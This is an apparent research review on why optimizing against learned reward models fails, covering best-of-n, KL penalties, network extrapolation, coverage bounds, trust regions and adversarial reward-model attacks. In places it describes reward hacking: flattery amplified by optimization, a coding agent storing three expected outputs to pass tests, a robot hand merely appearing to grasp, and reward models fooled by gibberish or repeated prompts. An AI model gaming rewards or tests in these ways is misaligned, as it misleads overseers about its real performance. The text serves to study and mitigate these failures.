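| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 |

A small error at the top of the ranking is enough to produce the whole curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes: the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It states that the curve can turn only once. This is true if q(u) turns at most once, but if q(u) changes direction several times, the curve can too. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount causes no decline, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

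*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for training with a KL penalty. They assume that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy has the same distribution but may rank responses in the wrong order. The trained policy then weights a response with proxy reward u by e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, a response at the top gets about 150 times the weight of one in the middle. In their calculations, performance with a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses seemed acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed at a larger one. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergences.

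This seems to leave two explanations, extrapolation and errors within the training distribution, but they are hard to distinguish for best-of-n. The highest-scoring of 60,000 responses usually comes from about the top 1/60,000 of the ranking. Gao and colleagues' 90,000 training comparisons contained 180,000 responses, so only about three of them would rank that high for their prompts. The reference policy can write such responses, but the reward model was trained on hardly any, much as an engineer might have no runs in one corner of the design region.

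PPO and DPO do move probability to responses that the reference policy would almost never write, so ordinary extrapolation is a more natural explanation for their decline. These experiments don't show how much each cause contributes. One way to find out would be to collect comparisons among the reference policy's highest-scoring responses and refit the reward model. If the decline then disappeared for best-of-n but remained for PPO, sparse data would explain the decline under best-of-n, and extrapolation would explain most of the decline under PPO.

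### Raters who are wrong

All these experiments use a gold model as the truth, so they can't detect mistakes that human raters make. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The person judging it preferred what they saw, so a perfectly fitted reward model would have made the same mistake.

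A bias that raters share does harm even when every response resembles the reward model's training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if flattering responses are over-represented among those with high rewards, stronger optimization makes them more common. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, and flattery adds 1 point to the reward without changing its spread. The formula for the best penalized policy then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(1/β). The share of flattering responses rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 69% with β = 1/3.

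This kind of failure may not show up as a decline in ratings. If the policy's evaluators have the same bias as the people who labeled the data, their ratings will keep rising. In that case, the policy's distance from the data doesn't signal the failure, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters won't help.

A learned gold model can be wrong in a similar way. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak began with the same line, yet the gold model rated this policy above the one trained with a reasoning judge. The researchers also had a different model compare policies from two of their settings, and it picked the ones the gold model favored in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

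### Where learned rewards are still used

In 2026, Liu and colleagues still described learned rewards as central to training language models. Learned rewards are useful for qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity, and for tasks where people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. Neither work reports how much each laboratory relies on these methods.

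In mathematics and programming, the reward can often come from a program that checks the answer or runs tests on the code. Liu and colleagues list such verifiable rewards among the field's recent extensions. A fixed check replaces the reward learned from comparisons, so there is no learned model to extrapolate.

Checkable rewards can also fail, but for a different reason. If the tests for a program cover only three inputs, a coding agent can pass by storing the three expected outputs. The tests measure exactly what their author wrote, but the author left something out, so the remedy is to repair the tests. Regression theory helps little here because the error isn't one of estimation. This failure and the failure of learned rewards are both often called reward hacking, which makes them easy to confuse.

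Rubrics fall between a learned reward and a fixed check. For each prompt, a language model writes a list of weighted criteria, and a second model decides whether a response meets each one. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the response names the correct diagnosis. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and a smaller version of it to apply them. Their first rubrics often gave excellent and merely good responses the same score, so they had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong responses from other models and add criteria that distinguished them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured how often its responses beat those of a stronger model of the same size. The refined rubrics raised the win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions and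 from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance questions. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the gains show better agreement with the model that wrote the rubrics. The health model's score also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on a benchmark with criteria from experts.

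## Where does the data of a neural network end, and how does it predict beyond that point?

Gao and colleagues blamed much of the fall in gold reward on reward models failing outside their training data. Checking that explanation requires a way to tell which responses are outside that data.

### The convex hull

Statisticians have long used the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. With two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of data points, with no negative weights. R. Dennis Cook used the hull in 1979 to mark the range of a regression. *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model* (Brooks, 1988) compared it with other common estimates of that range and gave a simple procedure for sorting new points into interpolation and extrapolation. In the etching experiment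 the hull is the square itself, so it excludes the point x₁ = 1.2, x₂ = 0, which the leverage rule includes.

With many inputs the hull stops being useful, because almost every new point is outside it. Suppose a computer picks N data points and one new point at random from a ball in d dimensions. For each data point x, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the big ball to x. Together, the small balls cover the whole hull. To see why, take a point y outside all of them. By elementary geometry, y·x is then less than y·y for every data point x. The same is true if we replace x with any weighted average of data points, so y can't be one of those averages. Each small ball has at most half the radius of the big one, and therefore at most 1/2^d of its volume. This gives

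P(new point inside the hull) ≤ N/2^d

With a million data points, the probability is below 0.1% in 30 dimensions and below 1 in 10²⁴ in 100 dimensions.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found the same pattern in real data. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and looked at random selections of the 512 numbers it computes for each image. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images, compared with 26% for 20 numbers and 1% for 30. They also cite a theorem that puts the required number of points near 2^(d/2)/d, but by the bound above, that is far too few for a single new point. It is roughly the number at which we can expect at least one data point to be inside the hull of the others.

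The problem also affects data with a simple underlying structure. Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a single curve and still needed exponentially more of them as the curve bent through more dimensions. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that in high dimensions nearly all of a shape's volume is close to its boundary, so a new point from the same source usually falls slightly outside the existing data.

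By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate on almost every test image, and they do it very well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a prediction is right. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer, which varied in only a few dimensions, and found that most test points were inside the hull there. But being inside the hull didn't seem to be what made predictions right.

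### Distance in features, and coverage

If distance between raw inputs doesn't show where the data ends, one can measure distance in the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from each input. Leverage can measure this distance if the features stay fixed. In simulations, Ash and colleagues found that a distance measure detected extrapolation more reliably when the data had fewer underlying dimensions, which is a reason to prefer a compact set of features.

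Another method is to train a small classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, used the classifier's average probability as a score, where 0.5 means that it can't tell the two apart and 1 means that it always can. They point out that the classifier can easily spot new inputs that are all of one kind already in the training data, even though the network probably handles them well. Comparing features can also miss a real difference, since a network may represent a strange text and an ordinary one almost identically.

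Coverage avoids geometry altogether. Let μ(y) be the probability that the source of the data produces response y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy does. The coverage ratio is π(y)/μ(y). If the ratio is never larger than C, then for any measure of error e(y) that can't be negative,

Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ μ(y) [π(y)/μ(y)] e(y) ≤ C Σ μ(y) e(y)

The average error under the new policy is therefore at most C times the average error on data from the source. The two policies from the summary example differ greatly on this measure, though each halved the probability of the short summary.

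| Response | Probability in the data | Ratio, policy A | Ratio, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Longer summary | 0.39 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Random characters | 0.01 | 1 | 50 |

Suppose the reward model's squared error averages 0.04 on the data. Under policy A the average can be at most 0.07. Under policy B it can reach 2, which happens if the reward model is perfect on both kinds of summary and wrong by 2 points on random characters. This error would barely show up in a held-out test, because random characters make up only 1% of the data.

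In principle, old data can be used to estimate the error under a new policy by weighting each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the source. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this requires people to judge a given response as they did before, and the source to produce everything the new policy produces. Even then, the estimate may be poor. In a sample of 1,000 responses from the source, about ten would consist of random characters, and those ten would carry half the weight for policy B.

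Best-of-n sampling makes an output at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, because the winner's position u in the reward ranking, scaled from 0 to 1, has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-1,000 can therefore multiply the reward model's average error by up to 1,000, even though the reference policy could have written every output.

The ratios grow quickly with response length. If a policy gives each token 10% more probability than the source did, the ratio is 97 for a 48-token summary and above 10⁴¹ for a 1,000-token response. Taken literally, a bound based on ratios that large is too loose to be useful. But the bound treats every text as unrelated to every other, whereas a reward model trained on one good summary will usually score a paraphrase of it similarly. Coverage therefore describes the worst case, in which the network doesn't generalize at all, and the actual error also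 depends on how it generalizes.

### Straight lines and growing confidence

A simple neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. As the input to a ReLU network moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the value that each first-layer unit passes to ReLU eventually stays on one side of zero. From then on, the unit's output either stays at zero or follows a straight line. The same then happens in each later layer, so the network's output eventually follows a straight line too.

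This argument doesn't establish how far away the line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, for an idealized two-layer network of infinite width, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became linear almost immediately outside the data, where straight lines explained more than 99% of their variation.

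A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate well only if the true function is also close to linear along each direction. Xu and colleagues' networks failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Suppose a network has learned x − 0.25x² perfectly between −1 and +1, then continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at x = 1. It will predict 2.25 at x = 4, where the true value is 0. The networks did extrapolate linear functions well, provided the training data covered every direction. When some inputs were always positive, or one never varied, the errors outside the data were much larger.

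For an optimizer, this kind of network is much like the engineer's plane. The slope depends on the direction, but if the line rises in a given direction, it keeps rising forever.

A classifier that extrapolates in a straight line also becomes nearly certain of its answer far from the data. If two classes start with equal scores and one gains 0.5 points on the other per unit of distance, its probability is 99.3% after 10 units and 99.995% after 20. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers become increasingly confident in almost every direction, under a mild condition on their weights. They also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits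 and between 8 and 28 for three other networks. The Bradley-Terry formula converts differences in reward into probabilities in the same way, so as a response's reward rises along a line, the predicted probability that people would prefer it approaches 100%.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but real images have a maximum brightness. That limit offers less protection when someone searches for images that raise the network's confidence. The digit network's confidence on ordinary noise images within the normal brightness range averaged only 46%, but it rose to 100% when Hein and colleagues adjusted the same images to increase it.

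### Networks that level off

Text can't be scaled up the way an image can be brightened, and modern language models also include normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained until they stop improving. Without normalization, some datasets lead to predictions that grow without limit, but a single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction over random starting weights bounded for every dataset and input. In small experiments, the predictions of networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of normalized networks soon flattened out.

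If a reward model normalizes its features just before the final weighted sum, the norm of the feature vector is bounded, and the reward can't exceed that bound times the norm of the weight vector. Typical language-model backbones normalize this way, so a reward model built on one has a bounded reward, whatever the policy writes.

A bounded prediction can still be badly wrong. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues prove grows with the number of training examples, and they say it may be far from tight. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that making a network deeper or wider doesn't make it more accurate outside the training region, because no data constrain it there. The paper extends this argument to transformers, the usual design for language models, because each transformer block contains an ordinary feedforward network.

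Kang and colleagues found, across seven image datasets and one of product reviews, that networks' predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a network trained to minimize squared error, the best such prediction is the average of the training labels.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" finds that a network's predictions often move toward a constant value as inputs become less familiar, and attributes this to how signals pass through the layers. Training aligns each layer's weights with the features of familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs align less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms, such as biases, dominate the output.

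This could make a system cautious by default. In one test by Kang and colleagues, a network predicted the reward for naming the object in a picture (+1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer). With ten possible objects, a random answer earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average. As noise was added to the pictures, the predicted reward for each answer drifted towards −3.5, and the system declined more often. A reward model that behaved like this would give strange responses an average score, so optimization would not favor them.

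But when the researchers altered images of digits to fool the network, the signal inside it grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. In another exception, a network trained to estimate people's ages gave higher estimates for photographs with speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

These findings are compatible because the unfamiliar inputs arose in different ways. Kang and colleagues mostly used inputs that nobody had selected for their scores. An optimizer selects inputs by score alone, so it tends to find the exceptions even if they are rare.

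### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

Tests of reward models show the same gap between inputs that are merely unusual and inputs that someone searched for. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions and answers of a popular reward model test in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. A reward model they had trained picked the better chat response 93.6% of the time on the original test and 78.3% on the rewritten one. On reasoning problems, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.9%.

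One of the rewrites showed that a leading reward model was using the answer's format as a shortcut. In the original mathematics problems, the right solution always had its answer in a box and the wrong one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that reward models grading each step of a solution overestimate the chance of success when a weaker language model is writing the solution, and that the error grows on harder competition problems. Recalibrating the scores removed most of the bias.

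A learned reward can stay reasonably accurate on answers from a new policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth model with 1.7 billion parameters. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The run was short and used questions with known answers, so the policy may not have changed very much.

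In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for reward model failures by using reinforcement learning to train a policy. The policy wrote responses that a target reward model scored above average and another reward model scored very low. Human judges then compared each of these responses with an ordinary one. The attack counted as a success if the judges preferred the ordinary response but the target model scored the policy's response higher.

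| Target reward model | Success after ordinary overoptimization | Success of the trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model could reward gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model rewarded text with no punctuation. All three were among the best on standard tests. The last column shows that a search can find such responses, but the middle column is a better guide to ordinary training, which has no second reward model steering it towards bad text.

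### Designing from a fixed dataset

Scientists face a similar problem when they design proteins, molecules or materials. They have a table of designs that somebody has already made and measured, and they want a better one without running many new experiments. So they fit a network f to the table and search for a design with a high prediction. The simplest search is gradient ascent, which starts from a good design in the data and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

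x_new = x + η∇f(x)

Here ∇f is the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature of the design, and η sets the step size. A protein is a string of amino acids, so the researcher first has to convert it into continuous numbers. Following this slope is steepest ascent without the trials. Hein and colleagues used essentially the same method to turn noise images into ones the network confidently classified as digits, so there is a serious risk that it will produce a design that the network scores highly but that doesn't work.

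Design-Bench, a set of test problems that Brandon Trabucco and colleagues published in 2022, lets researchers compare methods for optimizing a learned objective past the edge of its data. The problems include designing short DNA sequences, superconductors and the shapes of walking robots. Each method is given only a fixed dataset that leaves out the best designs, and it then generates a batch of new ones.

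The benchmark's main weakness is how it scores proposals. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight, and all of them have been measured, so their scores come from real data. Nobody can make every new superconductor that a method proposes, so those scores come from another model fitted to data. That model may be wrong about unusual materials too, much as a gold reward model may be wrong about unusual text. Comparisons also often use the best of 128 proposals, so a method can do well with one good design and 127 useless ones, which wouldn't suit a laboratory that can afford to make only three. Plain gradient ascent was competitive with much more elaborate methods, so either it is less dangerous than the theory suggests or the benchmark doesn't penalize its mistakes enough.

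### Training the predictor against its optimizer

In 2021 Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models, which change the predictor instead of the search. During training, they run gradient ascent on the current network, collect the designs it finds, and push their predicted values down while pushing the predictions for real data up. The network minimizes

½ × average over data of (f(x) − y)² + α [average of f over the finds − average of f over the data]

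where α sets the strength of the penalty. As the network changes, the search finds other designs, and training lowers those as well.

The effect is easy to work out for the engineer with 16 runs at −1 and +1. Apart from noise, every curve of the form

f(x) = −0.25 + x + c(x² − 1)

passes through both averages, so the data leave c undetermined. If c is zero or positive, the search runs off to large x, and the penalty pushes c down. If c is negative, the search stops at the peak, x = −1/(2c). Lowering c by a small amount lowers the prediction there by x² − 1 times that amount. The penalty therefore goes on reducing c as long as the peak is beyond x = 1, and would raise it again if the peak moved inside. With a light penalty, training settles at c = −0.5, and the fitted curve has its peak exactly at the edge of the data.

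An optimizer that uses this curve will choose x = 1 and get 0.75, as predicted. But the true function peaks at x = 2, so the cautious engineer misses a real improvement. The true curvature is −0.25, and nothing in the 16 runs favors −0.5 over it. The −0.5 comes from the method's assumption that untested designs the search scores highly are probably overrated.

Trabucco and colleagues reported that their method outperformed several earlier ones on tasks that included protein sequences, robot shapes and superconductors. A model produces the superconductor scores, so the same doubt about that model applies to them.

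Bukharin and colleagues did something similar for language. They added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than one the attack had found, then retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In their test with a gold model, the peak score was only slightly higher, so the main gain was a later and milder decline. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the responses the attack found were too similar.

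Their version lowers the score of an output the optimizer finds only if another reward model already scores it badly, whereas a conservative objective model lowers the scores of good and bad outputs alike. Their version therefore misses fewer improvements, but it can't catch a response that both reward models overrate. It also took three times as much compute as normal training.

### What carries over from polynomials

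For a polynomial of known degree, theory gives the exact rate at which the best possible prediction loses precision outside the data, but it gives no such rate for neural networks. A network's predictions there can rise in a straight line, flatten out or return to an average, depending on the network's design and the kind of input. A deliberate search can also find high scores where random sampling finds none.

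The data can't determine what happens where there are none. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on the function sin(x) between −π and π. One received x as input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% inside that range. Between π and 3π, the error of the network that received x rose to 155.9%, while the other's stayed at 0.3%.

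This works because somebody knew that the function repeats. A polynomial of degree 9 matches sin(x) to about 1% over the training range and then shoots away from it. If the polynomial had been the truth, the successful network would have been off by 99.8%. Held-out data from the same range are little help in choosing. Suppose two candidate functions typically differ by ε within the data, and there are n measurements with noise σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can pick the right candidate, whichever it is, with a probability higher than

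Φ(√n ε/(2σ))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With 100 measurements, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, that is 69%. Ten thousand measurements would separate those two candidates almost perfectly, but there are always others that agree more closely inside the data and still part ways outside.

All three assumptions in the table agree with the engineer's 16 runs.

| Assumption about untested settings | Prediction at x = 4 | Where an optimizer stops |
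|---|---|---|
| The trend continues in a straight line | 3.75 | Nowhere |
| Predictions return to the average | About −0.25 | Near x = 1 |
| The optimizer's finds are overrated (c = −0.5) | −3.75 | x = 1 |
| True function | 0 | x = 2 |

A single trial at x = 2 would help the engineer choose. The straight line predicts 1.75 there and the conservative curve predicts 0.25. The true value is 1 and the noise is 0.1, so one result would be enough to reject both.

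## Does limiting the distance from the data keep optimization safe?

The engineer with 16 runs could reject both rival predictions with a single trial at x = 2. The trust-region method in numerical optimization includes this kind of check at every step of a search. It uses an approximate model only within a set distance of the current point and changes that distance after comparing each prediction with a measurement.

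### A radius that depends on measurements

In each round, the optimizer finds the highest predicted point within the radius, measures the true function there and calculates

ratio = true gain / predicted gain

A ratio close to 1 means the model is accurate over that distance. Under a common rule, the optimizer moves to the new point if the ratio is positive, doubles the radius if the ratio is above 0.75, and cuts the radius to a quarter if the ratio is below 0.25.

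The engineer's fitted line is −0.25 + x, and the true function is x − 0.25x². The search below starts from x = 0 with a radius of 1.

| Step | Predicted gain | True gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Move, keep the radius |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Move, keep the radius |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Stay, cut the radius to 0.25 |
| 2 to 2.25 | 0.25 | −0.016 | −0.06 | Stay, cut the radius again |

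The search ends at the true peak, even though the line has no peak. A step of any length h to the right of x = 2 has a ratio of −0.25h, so the optimizer rejects it. Practical versions also refit the model after each move.

The table assumes exact measurements. With the engineer's noise of 0.1, the difference between two single trials has a standard error of 0.14. The ratio has a standard error of 0.14 for a step of 1 and 0.57 for a step of 0.25, so the test is least reliable for short steps. In NIST's chemical process, the plane predicted a gain of 11.3 points per step, and the observed yields give ratios of 1.35, 0.36 and −0.29 for the second, third and fourth steps. The rule would have stopped the engineer at the third setting, where the next experiment was centered. But five repeat runs at that setting gave yields that differed by up to 17 points, so any of these ratios could be badly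 wrong.

For a quadratic model, the highest point within the radius solves the same equation as in ridge analysis, with μ equal to zero if the model's peak lies inside the radius. But ridge analysis only gives the engineer a list of candidate settings, while a trust-region method measures one candidate and uses the result to set the next radius. Without that measurement, the radius is only a guess about how far the model stays accurate.

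### Limits on each update and on the total distance

Language-model training uses two limits, and people sometimes call both trust regions. One restricts how far a single update can move the policy from its previous version. The other restricts how far the policy can move from the reference policy over all of training.

The best-known methods of the first kind are trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, and PPO, which followed in 2017. Both use responses from the old policy to estimate how well a changed policy would score. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the response turned out. The estimated gain is the average of ρA. The estimate gets worse as ρ moves away from 1, because the old policy's responses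 are then less representative of what the new policy will write.

TRPO caps the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. PPO replaces ρA with

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function moves any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% more likely than before, so the optimizer has no reason to push further in that update.

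This limit is useful even when the reward is exact. In *ETR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so there was no learned reward to exploit. They argue that a fixed ε is wasteful. If a quadratic penalty replaces the clip, the best update maximizes ρA − (c/2)(ρ − 1)². The solution is ρ − 1 = A/c, so a larger advantage justifies a larger move. Their method raises ε by up to 0.1 for a large positive advantage and by up to another 0.1 for problems the model solves about half the time. On four mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 47.1% accuracy with ε = 0.2, 48.7% with ε = 0.28 and 51.5% with the adjustable limit.

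Limiting each update doesn't limit the total distance. If every update raised a token's probability by 20%, it would grow from 0.001 to 0.85 in 37 updates. A trust-region method measures the true objective after each step to check its approximation. The algorithm here also draws and scores fresh responses after each update, but when the reward is learned, those scores come from the reward model, so the algorithm never compares the proxy with the truth.

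### What the KL penalty does

Laboratories use the KL penalty to limit the total distance. The best policy under this penalty is the one from which DPO starts, π* = π_ref e^(r/β)/Z. To see why it is the best, write the reward in terms of π*, as DPO does, and substitute it into the penalized objective, which becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the best policy.

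For a given β, π* depends only on the proxy reward and the reference probabilities, so an overestimated reward raises a response's probability as much as an accurate reward of the same size. The penalty for making a rare response certain is only β log(1/p), where p is the response's reference probability. This is 6.9β for a one-in-a-thousand response and 13.8β for a one-in-a-million response. With β = 0.1, an overestimate of about 1.4 points is enough to offset the second penalty. The penalty only doubles between the two, even though the reward model will have been trained on about a thousand times fewer examples of the rarer response.

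Gao and colleagues tested the penalty at several strengths, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, which they compare to early stopping. At the same KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They left the penalty out of their other runs.

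An idealized form of training without a penalty suggests why stopping early resembles using a penalty. Suppose training raises the log probability of each response at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward. After time t, the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(tr), which is also the best policy under a penalty with coefficient β = 1/t. In this idealized case, stopping sooner has the same effect as using a larger β. Real PPO runs don't follow this path exactly, as the difference in proxy reward shows.

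Early stopping is useful, but it requires knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of the total KL divergence, and that, for reasons they didn't know, this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

In later experiments, too, a KL penalty alone often failed, but the results suggest that the direction in which a policy moves matters as well as the distance. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried several penalty strengths in a similar experiment with a gold model. The gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. With their own method, which restricts the kind of response instead of the distance,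 it was still rising at larger KL divergences. If that is right, the frontier of gold reward against KL divergence isn't fixed.

### Large errors at a small distance

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and, at the same time, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

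Their construction picks a high reward t and raises the probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least about c to the average reward, because each is worth more than t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) log [(c/t) / p(t)]

where p(t) is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for it, so the cost falls to zero.

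For example, suppose p(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. The responses above t then score 1.5t on average, so the average reward rises by about 15 whichever t we choose.

| Reward threshold t | Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time. If the enormous scores are errors, the entire 15-point gain is false. A light-tailed true reward can't have risen much on average, because the KL divergence is so small. If the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.002 allows its average to rise by at most 0.07.

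Kwa and colleagues show that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. When both are normally distributed, the best policy for a given penalty weight β raises the average of each by its variance divided by β.

Here, as in the example with odd options, the errors must be independent of the true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but they affect only responses whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then returns the average true reward to its starting value.

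Rewards for ordinary chat responses had been roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also used two real reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. The scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model again looked roughly normal, while those from Starling were harder to classify. When they searched for strings that Starling scored highly, the best scored only 2.24 and had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama chat model. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from that model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million draws per prompt to reach the same divergence.

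This makes sudden failure at a tiny distance seem less likely, at least for these models and this search. A reward on texts of limited length can't be heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many texts. The theorem still matters in practice if some of those texts have huge rewards, but a laboratory can prevent that by bounding the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bound can do harm where the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, clipping a trading system's profits would remove its incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

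The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely make both the reward and the KL divergence grow large. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues found to errors that depend on the true reward. But they note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on learned rewards works as well as it does.

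A bound in Wang and colleagues makes the role of the tails explicit. Let h(y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y. For every positive λ, the average error under a policy π is at most

(1/λ) [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref e^(λh)]

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the second term is infinite and the bound gives no protection. When it is finite, calculating it still requires knowing the largest errors, which a held-out sample may not contain.

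### A penalty that grows with the ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a penalty that depends on π(y)/π_ref(y) itself instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. It is closely related to the coverage coefficient

C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

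which equals 1 plus twice the divergence. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is s², the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π ≤ √(C s²)

A held-out test can estimate s², so using this bound doesn't require knowing the most extreme errors. In the summary example, the coefficient is 1.4 for policy A, which mostly writes longer summaries, and 25 for policy B, which writes random characters half the time. With a mean squared error of 0.04, the average error is at most 0.24 under policy A and 1.01 under policy B. If the reward model is wrong by 2 points on random characters and right about everything else, the actual average errors are 0.02 and 1.00. The bound is almost exact for policy B but loose for policy A, because no measure of distance alone can show whether a policy has moved towards the errors or away from them.

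Huang and colleagues add the new penalty to the KL penalty, with the same β for both. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was before optimization, apart from a constant factor. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,026.

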